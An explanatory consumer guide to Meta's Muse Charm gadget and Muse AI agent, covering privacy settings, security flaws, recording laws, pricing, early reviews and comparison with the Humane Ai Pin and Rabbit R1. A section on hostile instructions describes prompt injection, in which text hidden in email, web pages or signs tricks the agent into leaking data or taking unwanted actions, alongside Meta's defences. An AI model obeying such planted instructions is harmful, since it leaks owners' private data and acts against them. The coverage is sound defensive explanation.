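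Connected accounts hold far more information than the Charm's sensors will pick up. Permission to read email can expose years of messages, many of them written by other people. Owners can disconnect a service at any time, which stops Muse from fetching new data. Disconnecting may not erase what Muse has already saved or remembered, so a careful owner would also tell the agent to forget it.

### The "Help improve our AI models" setting

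Meta may use people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they turn off "Help improve our AI models" under "Data controls" in Muse's settings. The setting is on by default, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026), which draws on Meta's help guide.

Opting out also excludes a user's earlier interactions from future model development, but it doesn't undo training that has already used them.

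Axios reported that Meta may by default use the queries the AI model receives, which seems to conflict with Meta's statement that its policies forbid looking inside users' virtual machines. The likely explanation is that the model runs outside those machines, so Meta can train on a conversation without opening the machine that stores it.

Meta excludes from training any interactions that contain private messages, such as emails and Instagram direct messages. This exception is valuable because those messages often come from people who never agreed to Meta's terms. As GeekRadar describes it, the exclusion is for messages, so it may not cover a bank statement, a health record or meeting notes. An owner who wants to keep those out of training can turn the setting off.

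The switch doesn't affect Muse's memory. An owner can opt out of training and still have an agent that knows which hotel they like.

### The advertising promise

Meta says that Muse does not share a person's conversations, or the data in their virtual machine, with the company's ad systems. The promise is notable because Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising and, in December 2025, began using people's conversations with its Meta AI chatbot to personalise ads. Charm owners need the Meta AI app to set up the device, so they have both products on their phones and could easily confuse the two sets of rules.

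The Next Web pointed out that the promise is only a policy, so Meta could revoke it. The design of the standard virtual machine would not prevent that.

Meta's ad systems could also get information about an errand from online shops, many of which report purchases to Meta to measure their advertising. If Muse buys running shoes from one of these shops, the shop may report that order like any other. The owner might then see ads for running socks, even though Muse kept the conversation private.

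### Whether Meta can look inside

The central weakness is that Meta could technically look inside users' virtual machines, although its policies do not allow it. David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta Superintelligence Labs, acknowledged this ability to Wired on the day Muse launched, SiliconANGLE reported. Any company that runs ordinary cloud computers is in a similar position, but few ask for access to a person's email, finances, health data and home controls all at once.

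ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) quoted Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant, as saying he would not trust Meta with so much access to people's information and control over it, given the company's history. *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, described a widespread suspicion that Muse is another way to gather as much personal data as possible. Calli Schroeder, who wrote it, also objected to the word "agent" because it can suggest that the software has a duty to act in its user's interest, as a lawyer or an estate agent might, and Muse has no such duty.

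In a September video, Zuckerberg responded that Meta had designed Muse "from the ground up for privacy and security". He pointed to the secure store that hides passwords and card numbers from the agent, and promised a version that even Meta could not read. The password store is a real protection, but Jarrow was worried about Meta rather than the agent, and only the promised version would address that concern.

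Much of the distrust comes from Meta's record. In 2018 the company, then called Facebook, acknowledged that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million users. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which accused it of breaking an earlier privacy order. One of the FTC's complaints was that Facebook had asked people for phone numbers to secure their accounts and then used the numbers for advertising. Muse's users likewise give Meta information for one purpose and have to trust the company not to use it for another.

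In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had collected facial data without consent. The Texas law also covers fingerprints, so Meta has a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the Charm's fingerprint data on the device.

The FTC settlement requires Meta to review the privacy risks of new products before releasing them, so Muse and the Charm should both have been reviewed. These reviews are internal, and buyers can't read the results.

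### The confidential version

Meta promised at launch to introduce Muse Confidential VM "later this year". It would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the owner's data and conversations, with a key that only the owner holds.

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and as it crosses the internet. But a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever runs the computer can then, in principle, read it from memory. Confidential computing protects data during this step with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor enforces. The processor encrypts the area's memory so that the company running the server can't read it with its usual administrator tools. The processor can also produce a signed record of the software running there, which the owner's phone can check before it releases the decryption key.

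Meta has used the technique before. Its *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) described such a system for handling WhatsApp messages with AI. In May 2026 the company applied it to Incognito Chat, a private mode of Meta AI. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, praised that design but noted that outsiders could still verify it only in part. He also wrote that if Meta can't read conversations, it will find it harder to personalise ads and can't rely on staff to review the conversations its systems flag.

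Muse is harder to protect than Incognito Chat because it has to keep information about its owner for months and work while the owner is asleep. Incognito Chat doesn't need to keep anything after it replies. Muse's machine must therefore stay unlocked inside the protected area without the owner's phone nearby. Meta would also have to protect the requests the machine sends to the AI model, or the text could be readable there. If only the owner has the key, losing it could mean losing everything the agent has stored.

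The upgrade appears not to have arrived by 7 December, when Muse launched in the European Union. GeekRadar reported that day that Meta's help guide referred to the "standard" secure virtual machine, which leaves open the possibility of another kind. Meta then had just over three weeks left before its own deadline. Until the upgrade arrives, Charm owners are relying on the policy Singleton described.

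Even a finished Confidential VM would leave some risks. Google could still read a Gmail user's email, for example, and an attacker could still trick the agent.

### Flaws in the isolation

The virtual machines also have to isolate users from each other and from Meta's internal systems. Shortly before launch, Meta's engineers found flaws in that isolation. Citing internal documents and a source inside Meta, Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal databases.

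The virtual machines share physical hardware, and a flaw in the software that separates them can let an attacker escape from one of them. Security engineers call this a virtual machine escape. The worst outcome for an owner would be a stranger reading the files and account details in the owner's machine.

The repair work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted several weeks. Several teams worked nights and weekends, and the problem reached Zuckerberg. According to an internal post, engineers reduced the number of systems that agents could reach and limited where the machines could connect.

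Koebler's source said Meta had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the launch, and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

An anonymous employee's view of what colleagues think is weak evidence of a future breach, and companies often rush to fix security problems before a big release. The spokesperson's reply didn't address the complaint about haste. The best evidence for Meta is that its own staff found these flaws before the public could use Muse, though outside researchers have since found others.

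Meta opened its bug bounty programme for Muse to everyone on launch day. It offers rewards of up to $300,000, with the highest for an escape from the virtual machine.

### Hostile instructions in web pages and email

An attacker can misuse the agent without breaking the isolation if the agent follows instructions hidden in text it reads. This attack, called prompt injection, may require only one message in the owner's inbox.

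Meta groups the possible harm into leaks of private data, actions the user didn't want, and disruption of the system. Under its guidance for developers, the "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should do no more than two of these things in one session unless a person supervises it: read untrusted material, have access to private data, and make changes or communicate with the outside world.

Muse often needs all three. To answer an email about a dinner, it reads a message from someone else, checks a private calendar and sends a reply. The approval step supplies the human supervision, which is why its permission requests matter so much.

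To limit the damage, Meta relies on Sentinel, the separate password store and the models that look for signs of manipulation. It also tested the system with simulated attacks, as Sheasha explained. Meta offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. The size of that reward suggests Meta takes the threat seriously and expects some attacks to work.

These measures limit what a tricked agent can do, but they still depend heavily on the owner. If the owner has given Muse standing permission to send messages, a harmful message may go out without a new approval request. When a request does appear, the owner has to notice that something is wrong with it, which is harder on the Charm's small screen than on a phone. The cameras add another source of untrusted text, since a sign or leaflet can contain instructions just as a web page can.

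Patrick Wardle, a specialist in the security of Apple devices, is more worried about the owner's computer. He told people not to install Muse because malicious software on the computer could use the agent's access to "invisibly hijack" their digital lives, ABC News reported. The Charm is probably harder to attack than a computer, since it has a fingerprint lock and isn't built to run other companies' apps. But its owner's Muse is also available on other devices, and an attacker who breaks into any one of them could reach it.

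### People near the Charm

Bystanders can't opt out of training or tell Muse to forget them, as the owner can, and they may not know that the Charm is listening.

Meta's glasses have a small light that comes on when the camera records. It is unclear whether the Charm has one, and Skimwire found no mention of one on Meta's product page. The screen gives some warning, since Meta's picture of the note-taking function shows live notes on the display. But a person across the table could see the notes only if the screen faced them, and not if the Charm was in a shirt pocket.

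US federal law and most states allow people to record a conversation they are taking part in without telling the others. About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone's consent. California's rule protects confidential conversations and lets a person sue for $5,000 per violation. In Washington, announcing the recording to everyone present is enough, as long as the announcement is also recorded.

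These laws apply to meeting notes because the Charm has to capture the sound before software can turn it into text. Deleting the audio afterwards probably wouldn't make up for a lack of consent. In New York, where one person's consent is enough, an owner can usually take notes of their own meeting without asking. If a colleague joins by video from California, that state's stricter rule may apply. An owner who leaves the room while the Charm keeps recording is no longer part of the conversation, so the recording could be illegal even in New York.

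The simplest course is to ask everyone before recording, and to stop if someone objects. But a person who agrees to notes hasn't necessarily agreed to have their words used to train AI. In August 2025 a Californian sued Otter.ai, which makes meeting-notes software, claiming that it had recorded people without permission and used their conversations to train its AI. A Charm owner who leaves "Help improve our AI models" on may be agreeing to such training on behalf of everyone in the room.

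## Price, ordering and the cellular plan

The Muse Charm costs $299, including a year of cellular service from Verizon. After that, owners will have to pay to keep the 5G connection, and Meta had not published that price when the device went on sale.

### How to buy one

To order online, a buyer asks Muse for a Charm in the agent's mobile app, then reviews and approves the purchase. This limits online sales to people who already use Muse or are willing to start. Meta sells the Charm only to adults in the United States, according to GeekRadar.

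The alternative is one of Meta's own Meta Lab stores. Shoppers there can hold a Charm before paying.

Faisal (2026), in *Meta Won't Rule Out a Phone-Like Device for Muse*, wrote that Meta was selling the Charm "in limited quantities at first", but gave no number. A small first run would not be surprising, since Meta reportedly had only a few working prototypes in late September.

### The box, accessories and returns

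The Charm comes with a strap, but it is unclear whether the box also contains a charger or cable. Meta sells cases and other straps separately, at prices that are also unclear. One of its photographs shows a Charm in a clear case clipped to a tote bag, and carrying it that way may bring the total above $299.

Shipping and returns are free, according to Skimwire, but the return window is unclear and worth checking before approving the order. It is also unclear whether a replacement for a faulty Charm would keep the rest of the free year of cellular service, because Meta ties the offer to a single device.

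### Outside the United States

The Muse agent is available in more countries than the Charm. It reached the UK in November 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Meta is open to building a smartphone, buoyed by Muse Charm success*) and the European Union on 7 December. Meta offered the Charm only in the US and does not appear to have set a date for selling it anywhere else.

The Charm needs Muse to work, so Meta has to launch the agent in a country before selling the device there. It would also need a local mobile carrier to replace Verizon, unless it sold the Charm as a Wi-Fi device.

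Americans who travel abroad will probably also have to rely on Wi-Fi or a paired phone, because Verizon's service for the Charm works only in supported areas of the US.

### The free year from Verizon

The 12 free months start when the owner first activates the cellular service, not when they buy the device. The owner activates it by setting up a carrier account in the Meta AI app, and has until 31 December 2027 to do so. Activating on that last day would give free service until the end of 2028.

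Owners who will mostly use the Charm at home can therefore start on Wi-Fi and save the free year for later. Once the year starts, it presumably keeps running even if the Charm isn't being used.

The offer covers one device and one Meta account. *Meta's Muse Charm Goes on Sale at $299* (Hale, 2026) reports that the plan can't move between accounts. Someone giving a Charm as a gift should therefore let the recipient activate it, and someone buying a used one should assume the free service is gone.

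Speeds may also drop after the owner uses a certain amount of data in a month. Meta's published terms do not give the amount, but speech uses little data. If the Charm sends compressed speech at 32 kilobits per second, a reasonable rate for a voice call, an hour of talking uses about 14 megabytes. Ten hours of meeting notes a week would use roughly 600 megabytes a month. Photographs use more data, so an owner who often uses the cameras is more likely to reach the threshold and to notice the slower speed.

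Siegler (2026), in *Third Time's a Muse Charm*, called the free year "actually quite a deal" and wrote that Meta was subsidising it. He compared it to Amazon's first Kindle e-reader, which included free cellular service so that it would work straight out of the box. The comparison is slightly too generous, because the Charm's free service ends after a year and the device does not work straight out of the box. Kindle owners paid no monthly fee for the connection, and Amazon made money when they used it to buy books.

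### What works without a plan

After the free year, "a paid plan is required to continue cellular service", according to the legal disclosures that Skimwire quoted. The wording suggests that the service stops unless the owner chooses to pay. Skimwire wrote on 1 December that Meta had not said what would still work without a plan. A day later, GeekRadar found in Meta's connectivity guide that the Charm can still get online over Wi-Fi or through a paired phone.

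The type of connection should make little difference to what the agent can do. An owner at home or in an office could still make requests, take notes and approve purchases. Outdoors, the Charm would need the owner's phone nearby and use some of its data.

Losing 5G would still remove much of the reason to own the device. At home, a phone is usually nearby, and the Muse app on it costs nothing extra. Siegler was otherwise unimpressed by the hardware, but he considered its own cellular connection and voice control its two most interesting features.

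### Free and paid versions of Muse

People can use Muse without paying. T3, the British magazine Hall writes for, described the agent as "completely free" when it reached the UK.

The Charm does not appear to need a paid subscription, since GeekRadar's account of Meta's setup instructions does not mention one. Paying might still improve the agent on the Charm, because subscribers were due to get the Muse Wonder model first. But they would get the same benefit on their phones, so it makes sense to count the subscription as a cost of Muse and not of the device.

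### The cost over two years

An owner who activates the cellular service immediately pays $299 plus twelve months of plan fees over two years. A paid Muse tier would add twenty-four months of subscription fees.

The table uses assumed prices. It shows the cellular plan at about $10 a month, which US carriers have often charged to connect a smartwatch, the closest comparison for a small device with its own data connection. It also shows $20 a month, in case the Charm's plan costs more. It assumes $20 a month for a paid Muse tier, long a common price for an AI subscription. The totals exclude taxes, carrier fees and accessories.

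| Cellular service in the second year | Two-year cost with free Muse | Two-year cost with a paid tier at $20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| None, only Wi-Fi or a paired phone | $299 | $779 |
| Plan at $10 a month | $419 | $899 |
| Plan at $20 a month | $539 | $1,019 |

At the smartwatch rate, two years of cellular service would add 40% to the Charm's purchase price. That is affordable for someone who uses it every day, but most owners will keep their phones and pay two monthly bills.

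An owner could avoid paying for cellular service for two years by waiting a year to activate the free service. Someone who bought a Charm in December 2026, used it over Wi-Fi for a year and activated the free service in December 2027 would have paid only $299 by December 2028, but would have had no 5G for the first year.

### Whether the Charm has sold well

The claim that the Charm is a success comes from the headline of Hall's article, which T3 published on 4 December, the day after the device reached stores. The article refers to a "positive reception", and its summary reads: "Meta reports demand for Meta Charm exceeded demand." This is obviously a slip, and Hall may have meant that demand exceeded supply, which would point to a shortage, or that it exceeded Meta's expectations, which nobody outside the company can check.

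Hall's article seems to draw on a Bloomberg podcast interview with Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. Two other reports on that interview do not support the claim. Horne (2026), in *Meta says Muse could expand to watches, home devices*, did not mention sales, and Faisal left open whether Meta would sell even the limited first run. The timing also makes the claim doubtful, because Bloomberg reported the interview on 3 December, when Bosworth could have known about two days of orders at most.

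Even a confirmed sell-out would show little about demand unless the number of devices on sale was also known. People had downloaded the Muse app 2.5 million times by 21 September. Selling one Charm for every hundred downloads would take 25,000 devices, so a smaller first run could sell out even if interest among Muse users was very low.

Meta's announcement, as quoted by Hutchinson, said that "millions of people already use Muse". That figure is for the agent, which is free to try, and does not show how many people would pay $299 for a separate way to reach it. The number of sign-ups through the "Notify me" button on Meta's product page might be a better measure of interest in the device, but Meta does not appear to have released that number or any sales figures.

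Siegler argues that it "really doesn't matter" whether the Charm is a hit, because Meta intends to launch many other devices for the same agent. So Meta's openness to building more Muse hardware doesn't show that the Charm is selling.

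## What early testers found

Mark Gurman of Bloomberg used a Muse Charm for about a week and got it to complete several real errands, but concluded that it offers little beyond the Muse app on a smartwatch. Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar briefly tried someone else's Charm and was far more enthusiastic. Josh Rubin of Cool Hunting carried one for a few days to see whether it could be useful without much of his data.

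### The three tests

Gurman's review appeared on 1 December, the day orders opened. He must have had his Charm since late November, presumably from Meta, because the public couldn't buy one yet. According to Skimwire's summary of his post about the test, the device ordered food, booked a haircut, posted an Instagram Story and handled email. It couldn't make ordinary calls or send messages through iMessage, Apple's texting service, and the audio stuttered on weak connections. Gurman called it "version zero of something bigger".

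Ulanoff's TechRadar article, *I just met Meta's Muse Charm*, came out a day later. He didn't have a Charm, but he found a woman who had owned one for a day, and they explored it together. She may not have been an ordinary customer, since even an order placed on the first day would have had to arrive almost immediately. The device ran her own Muse, whose character she had customised as a tiny woman with curly blonde hair. Ulanoff could judge how the Charm looked and felt, but not what it would be like to rely on it for his own errands.

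He found it "instantly more compelling" than any other AI hardware he had tried. He attributed this partly to its mix of cuteness and usefulness, and partly to his existing relationship with Muse. The second reason has more to do with the agent than the device, so someone who has never used Muse might react differently.

Rubin had his Charm from about 30 November, when he interviewed its designers. Cool Hunting published his article, which is mainly about the design studio, on 3 December, so he had at most three days with the device. His question is still a good one, because Gurman's test depended on giving Muse access to personal accounts. Even requests that need no connected account go to Meta's servers, so a test like Rubin's can show how useful the Charm is with little personal data, but not without any.

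Most other articles from launch week were written without testing the Charm. MacRumors and GadgetBond described it from Meta's announcement. Bell tried the ordering process but not the device itself. Skimwire took the specifications from CNBC and The Verge's launch reports and illustrated its article with an AI-generated picture of a generic gadget. These articles are useful for prices and features, but their agreement doesn't show that the features work well.

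### How well it handled errands

Gurman had Muse post an Instagram Story, which is fairly easy for Meta's agent because Meta owns Instagram. Ordering food and booking a haircut are better evidence of Muse's ability because they involve outside businesses, each with its own menu or calendar. Muse also asks its owner to approve purchases and posts, so the test presumably included some approvals on the Charm's small screen.

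But buyers can't judge how reliable the Charm is from a list of completed errands alone. They would also need to know how many requests failed and how often Gurman had to correct Muse. If booking a haircut takes four attempts, for example, calling the salon is faster.

These successes are also mostly evidence about Muse, since the same request from a phone should lead to the same booking.

Two months before the Charm went on sale, Radochia (2026) described a more detailed test of the agent, using its phone app, in *I tried Meta Muse for a week* for Android Authority. He collects vintage electronics and asked Muse to search eBay twice a day. At first it returned items that were in bad condition or not quite what he wanted. He then told it to look only for items that were new in the box or in excellent condition, put new listings first and leave out auctions without a fixed "Buy It Now" price.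 After that, he wrote, it "worked perfectly" and saved him about half an hour of searching each night.

Radochia also connected his Gmail account. Muse found an important message he had missed among the many he gets from public relations agencies, and it tracked whether he had replied. He was less comfortable letting an AI buy things, so purchasing is the weakest part of his test, though it is the strongest part of Gurman's. Both agree that Muse can do useful work with email.

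His experience is less encouraging for the Charm. The eBay search needed a few minutes of instructions and then ran twice a day on its own, so starting a few seconds sooner would have made almost no difference. It returned lists of items, which are easier to compare on a phone than on a 2-inch screen. The Charm is better suited to small requests that come up during the day, such as ordering lunch.

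### Speed, sound and battery life

Gurman's list of errands and Ulanoff's first impression don't show whether the Charm is faster, which was Zuckerberg's main claim for it. The Charm can shorten only the time it takes to make a request, since it doesn't change how long Muse needs to carry it out.

Gurman complained specifically about stuttering. In a spoken conversation with Muse, sound has to travel to Meta's servers and back without long gaps, and a voice that stops for even one second is hard to follow. Stuttering matters more on the Charm than on a phone because, as MacRumors noted, voice is the Charm's main means of control. A phone user with a poor signal can type the request and read the answer.

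It is unclear whether the fault was in the device, Verizon's network or Meta's service. A week of daily use is more likely to reveal such a fault than a short session, which may partly explain why Gurman was less enthusiastic about the Charm than Ulanoff.

Meta claims the battery lasts up to 24 hours, a figure repeated in GadgetBond and other launch reports. Ulanoff could not have checked this in one brief session. A tester who had the device for a week could, but their figure would mean little without a description of how they used it.

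### The character and use in public

Ulanoff was surprised by how much he liked the Charm. It felt more substantial in his hand than he had expected, and he compared it to a smooth black rock. He found the display colourful and sharp.

Radochia responded similarly to the character on his phone. He replaced the standard mascot, which he described as a cross between a Teletubby and a Labubu doll, with an orange cat called Lotus, and enjoyed watching it type at its laptop while it worked. He thinks the friendly design will matter more than people expect, because many still find AI daunting.

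The character therefore appeals to people who don't have a Charm. *Your Wear OS watch can now run Meta's Muse AI agent* (Mehta, 2026) reports that it is also on watches, where it fills most of the screen. The Charm adds a pleasant object to hold while looking at the character. Siegler, who wrote a commentary on the device rather than a test of it, attributed that appeal to novelty. He could be right, since the Charm that won Ulanoff over was a day old. A tester who still carried one in March would be better evidence that the appeal lasts.

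TechRadar's headline calls the Charm "not at all weird", but Ulanoff tried it with someone who was happy to show it to him. On a train, an owner who asks Muse to book a doctor's appointment may have to say the doctor's name and the reason for the visit in front of strangers. Headphones keep only Muse's answer private. Other passengers may also object to the microphones and cameras.

### The same agent on phones and watches

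The main objection to the Charm is that people can already use Muse for free on devices they own. The phone app came first. Meta added an Apple Watch version on 9 November 2026, and two days later Mehta reported that Muse was also available on Wear OS, Google's smartwatch software.

Apple Watch owners can text Muse, dictate a message or call it, according to MacRumors' *Meta's Muse AI Agent Comes to Apple Watch* (2026). They can also put a shortcut on the watch face. Muse is also built into Instagram, Facebook and other Meta apps, so someone can get help with a Story without leaving Instagram.

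This objection grew stronger in early November, when Meta added real-time voice conversations to Muse, a feature Mehta compared to Google's Gemini Live. By the time anyone could buy a Charm, the main way of using it was also available on phones.

| | Charm | Phone | Smartwatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost to someone who owns the device in the other columns | $299 | None | None |
| Starting a spoken request | Press the side button | Unlock the phone and open Muse | Open Muse, with a watch-face shortcut on Apple Watch |
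| Making a request silently | Voice is the main input | Type it | Text it on Apple Watch |
| Showing Muse an object | Two cameras | Phone's cameras | Most watches have no camera |
| Using Muse without a phone nearby | Yes, over Wi-Fi or 5G | Not applicable | Not on Wear OS; unclear on Apple Watch |
| Ordinary calls and texts | No | Yes | Yes on many models, sometimes through a phone |

Gurman's verdict that the Charm adds little over the watch app deserves weight because he reached it after a week in which the device successfully did errands for him. Siegler went further, arguing that a Mac, an iPhone or an Apple Watch does everything the Charm can, and does it better. He considers the watch slimmer and more capable.

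That seems right about the iPhone but overstated about the watch. An Apple Watch has no camera, so its wearer can't show Muse a poster or a product. A watch may also depend on a phone. Mehta described the Wear OS app as a remote control for talking to the agent and approving tasks, and wrote that it still needs a phone to run the agent. The watch app presumably reaches Meta's servers through the phone.

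An Apple Watch with its own cellular connection would be the Charm's strongest competitor. If Muse works on one without an iPhone nearby, the watch does most of what the Charm does and can also make calls. Even someone who owns neither device has to weigh the Charm against other uses for $299.

The free version of Muse also allows a lot of use. With his news, eBay and email jobs all running, Radochia used about 6% of his weekly allowance a day, or roughly 42% over the week. Meta measures Muse's work in tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model processes. People who need more can pay $20 a month for 500 million tokens a week, or $100 for 3 billion. The Charm only gives its owner another way to reach the agent, and its price would cover almost 15 months of the $20 plan, which lets the agent do more.

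AppleInsider's *Muse AI now available on Apple Watch, but don't bother with it* (2026) argued that the agent's risks, including those to privacy, outweigh its benefits. The Charm connects to the same agent, so the same objection applies to it.

### The case for a second device

The Charm still has three possible advantages: one-press access, freedom from the phone and fewer distractions.

The Charm opens Muse with one press, but a phone can be almost as quick. Radochia kept Muse on his home screen, so he only had to unlock his phone and tap an icon. Recent iPhones also have an Action button that owners can set to open an app. A watch may be quicker than either device because it is already on the wrist, while a Charm could be in a bag.

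The advantage is therefore greatest for people who don't wear a smartwatch and make many short requests. It hardly matters for someone who gives Muse two long jobs a week.

The better argument for the Charm is that people can leave their phone at home, the point GeekRadar chose for its headline. Gurman's test partly supports this. Food, a haircut and email cover a fair amount of what a person might need during an afternoon out, and the Charm has its own connection, so none of them should require a phone nearby.

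The same test also shows the Charm's limits. An owner who had left the phone behind could order dinner through Muse but couldn't answer an iMessage. Even talking to Muse could be difficult if the signal was weak. Most people will accept these limits for a walk or a trip to the gym, but not for a whole day, particularly as the Charm can't call the emergency services. A full day in a city with the phone switched off at home would be a harder test, especially if plans changed.

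The third argument is that a phone distracts its owner. Someone who picks it up to book a haircut may see a message, open Instagram and forget the haircut. The Charm has no screen full of apps, so its owner can make the request and put the device away.

This is plausible, but the early tests do little to support it. Gurman used the Charm to post on Instagram, one of the distractions people might hope to avoid. Muse can also add interruptions. Radochia had it send him news every couple of hours as well as the eBay results, and an owner who received all of that on a Charm might look at it as often as they would a phone. Most owners will probably carry a phone as well anyway.

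Radochia saved time because Muse took over a search he used to do himself, and he needed no new hardware for that. To find out whether the Charm reduces distraction, a tester would have to compare their phone use for several weeks before and after buying one.

People who are unsure about buying the Charm can first put Muse on their phone's home screen for a month and count the times they would have used it if the phone had been quicker to reach. If that happens several times a day, the Charm may be worth $299 to them.

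## Comparison with the Humane Ai Pin and the Rabbit R1

The startups Humane and Rabbit delivered pocket-sized AI gadgets in 2024. Like Meta, they had to persuade people who already owned a phone to buy a separate device. Humane's Ai Pin stopped working within a year of its first deliveries. The Rabbit R1 still works, but Rabbit no longer makes it.

### The Humane Ai Pin

Imran Chaudhri, a former Apple designer, and Bethany Bongiorno, a former Apple software manager, founded Humane in 2018. They began taking orders for the Ai Pin in November 2023 and delivered the first ones in April 2024. The pin was a small aluminium square that a magnetic battery held to the wearer's clothes. It had no screen, so a laser projected text onto the wearer's palm. The wearer moved through menus by tilting that hand and pinching its fingers.

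Humane promoted the pin as an alternative to a smartphone and gave it its own phone number. It cost $699, plus $24 a month for AI and cellular service. The first year cost $987, more than three times the price of a Charm.

Most reviewers hated the Humane Ai Pin. In *The downfall of AI startup Humane reveals the perils*, Lazzaro (2025) recalls that the YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee called it "the worst product I've ever reviewed". The pin often failed to complete a request, or took so long that the wearer could have used a phone. TechRadar's *Humane AI Pin review roundup* also lists overheating and a laser display too dim to read in daylight. According to Cult of Mac, the pin couldn't open the owner's calendar or set a timer. When David Pierce of The Verge asked it for a Beyoncé song, he got an error message that included instructions for the software.

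Inverse's reviewer was more positive. After a bad start, he had a much better week with the Ai Pin, which also survived falling off his shirt in the rain.

Humane hoped to sell 100,000 pins in the first year. By August 2024 it had sold about 10,000 and taken back 3,000, according to Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell*, which draws on internal documents that The Verge published. MacRumors' *Returns of Humane AI Pin Outpacing Sales* (2024) gives total sales of about $9 million and returns of $1 million. The $1 million probably covers only some of the returned pins, since 3,000 pins would be worth $2.1 million at full price.

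The pin's charging case was also a fire risk. Humane told owners to stop using it and, in October 2024, recalled about 10,500 cases through the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). CPSC's *Humane Recalls Charge Case Accessory for Ai Pin* (2024) lists one report of a case melting and no injuries. That month Humane also cut the pin's price to $499, without the original accessories.

On 18 February 2025, HP announced that it would pay $116 million for Humane's software platform, many of its staff, and more than 300 patents and patent applications (HP, 2025). Investors had put over $240 million into Humane. HP didn't want the pin itself, so Humane shut it down ten days later.

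On 28 February the pins lost their connection to Humane's servers, so calls, texts and AI answers stopped working. The remaining functions were of little use. 404 Media's *The Humane AI Pin* (2025) gives checking the battery level as an example. Humane refunded only pins shipped since 15 November 2024. Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, estimated that the first buyers had spent at least $1,000. That is about right, since the $699 price and eleven monthly fees come to $963 before tax.

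Owners had no clear legal claim to longer service. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* explains that US consumer law doesn't specify how long companies must support a connected device.

### The Rabbit R1

Jesse Lyu, Rabbit's founder and chief executive, presented the R1 in January 2024 at CES, the electronics show in Las Vegas. It is a bright orange handheld with a small touchscreen, a scroll wheel, a talk button and a rotating camera. It cost $199 with no subscription, and the first 10,000 sold out in 24 hours, according to Rabbit's own timeline, *building in public*.

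Rabbit's main promise was a "large action model" that would operate apps and websites for the owner, using the same buttons and menus as a person, so that Rabbit wouldn't need a special connection to every service. Lyu demonstrated it with taxis, tickets and takeaway food. 字母榜's *爆火了的Muse和Instinct们不能做的，OS3能？* (2026), a Chinese commentary sympathetic to Rabbit, notes that companies have used much the same errands to show off agents ever since, because anyone can see whether the errand was done.

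When the R1 reached buyers that spring, it connected to only a few services, including Uber and DoorDash, and those connections often failed. Engadget's reviewer called it "a $199 AI toy that fails at almost everything", according to Engadget's later article *Rabbit plots its redemption arc*. Even opening the settings was tedious, because the touchscreen didn't respond like a phone's. Rabbit didn't release an agent that could navigate unfamiliar websites until October 2024, about six months after the first deliveries.

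Mishaal Rahman, a journalist at Android Authority, got Rabbit's interface running on an ordinary Android phone, which strengthened the suspicion that the R1 could have been an app. Lyu disputed this, saying the R1 depended on customised software and Rabbit's servers.

In June 2024 a group of researchers called Rabbitude reported a more serious problem. They had found API keys, which let one company's software use another's service, written directly into Rabbit's code. They said anyone with the keys could read every answer the R1 had given, including answers with personal information. Rabbit then replaced the keys. The R1's microphone listens only while the owner holds the button, and its camera normally faces a part of the case that blocks the lens, but these protections did not help because the keys gave access to answers that had already left the device.

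Rabbit kept improving the R1. A redesigned operating system in 2025 let owners create small apps by describing them, and an update in early 2026 let the R1 control a Windows or Mac computer. TechRadar's *rabbitOS 2 gives the Rabbit R1 a bold new look* describes a loyal following of tinkerers. One of them, Belshaw, replaced Rabbit's software with a version of Android and wrote about it in *The Rabbit R1 is too cute to be e-waste*.

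Lyu says Rabbit has shipped more than 100,000 R1s, with fewer than 5% returned, according to TechSpot's *Rabbit launches OS3, an agentic AI platform for desktop, Telegram, and iMessage*. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many people still use the device. Buyers are also less likely to return a $199 curiosity than a $699 phone replacement.

By September 2026 Rabbit had 15 employees and was selling its last R1s, with no plan for an R2. Its new product, OS3, is an agent that people can use from a web browser, Telegram or iMessage, with or without an R1. Rabbit released it the day before Zuckerberg showed the Charm.

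### The three devices side by side

The table describes each device as it first reached buyers. The battery figure for the Charm is Meta's own claim.

| | Humane Ai Pin | Rabbit R1 | Muse Charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $699 | $199 | $299 |
| Running cost | $24 a month | No subscription; mobile data extra | Free cellular service for a year, then an unpublished price |
| Screen | None; laser projection onto the palm | 2.88-inch touchscreen | Touchscreen of about 2 inches |
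| Cameras | One | One, rotating | Two |
| Connection | Wi-Fi and cellular | Wi-Fi, or 4G with the owner's SIM card | Wi-Fi, 5G or a paired phone |
| Battery | Small, with swappable magnetic packs | Weak until an update a week later | Up to 24 hours |
| Dependence on a phone | None, and no way to link one | None | Needed for setup |
| What the assistant could do | Answer questions, translate, call and text; no calendar or timers | Answer questions and describe pictures; unreliable orders through a few services | Order food, book appointments, handle email, take notes |
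| Who pays for the servers | Humane, with help from the monthly fee | Rabbit, from device sales and investment | Meta, with help from Muse subscribers |

The Charm is the only one of the three whose assistant had a large audience before the device went on sale. Humane and Rabbit had to persuade people to try an unfamiliar assistant and pay for a gadget at the same time.

### Weak models and missing connections

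The AI models of 2024 were a large part of the problem. Humane used several, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and all of them made things up. They were also poor at long tasks, in which each step depends on the one before. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step booking without error only about 60% of the time.

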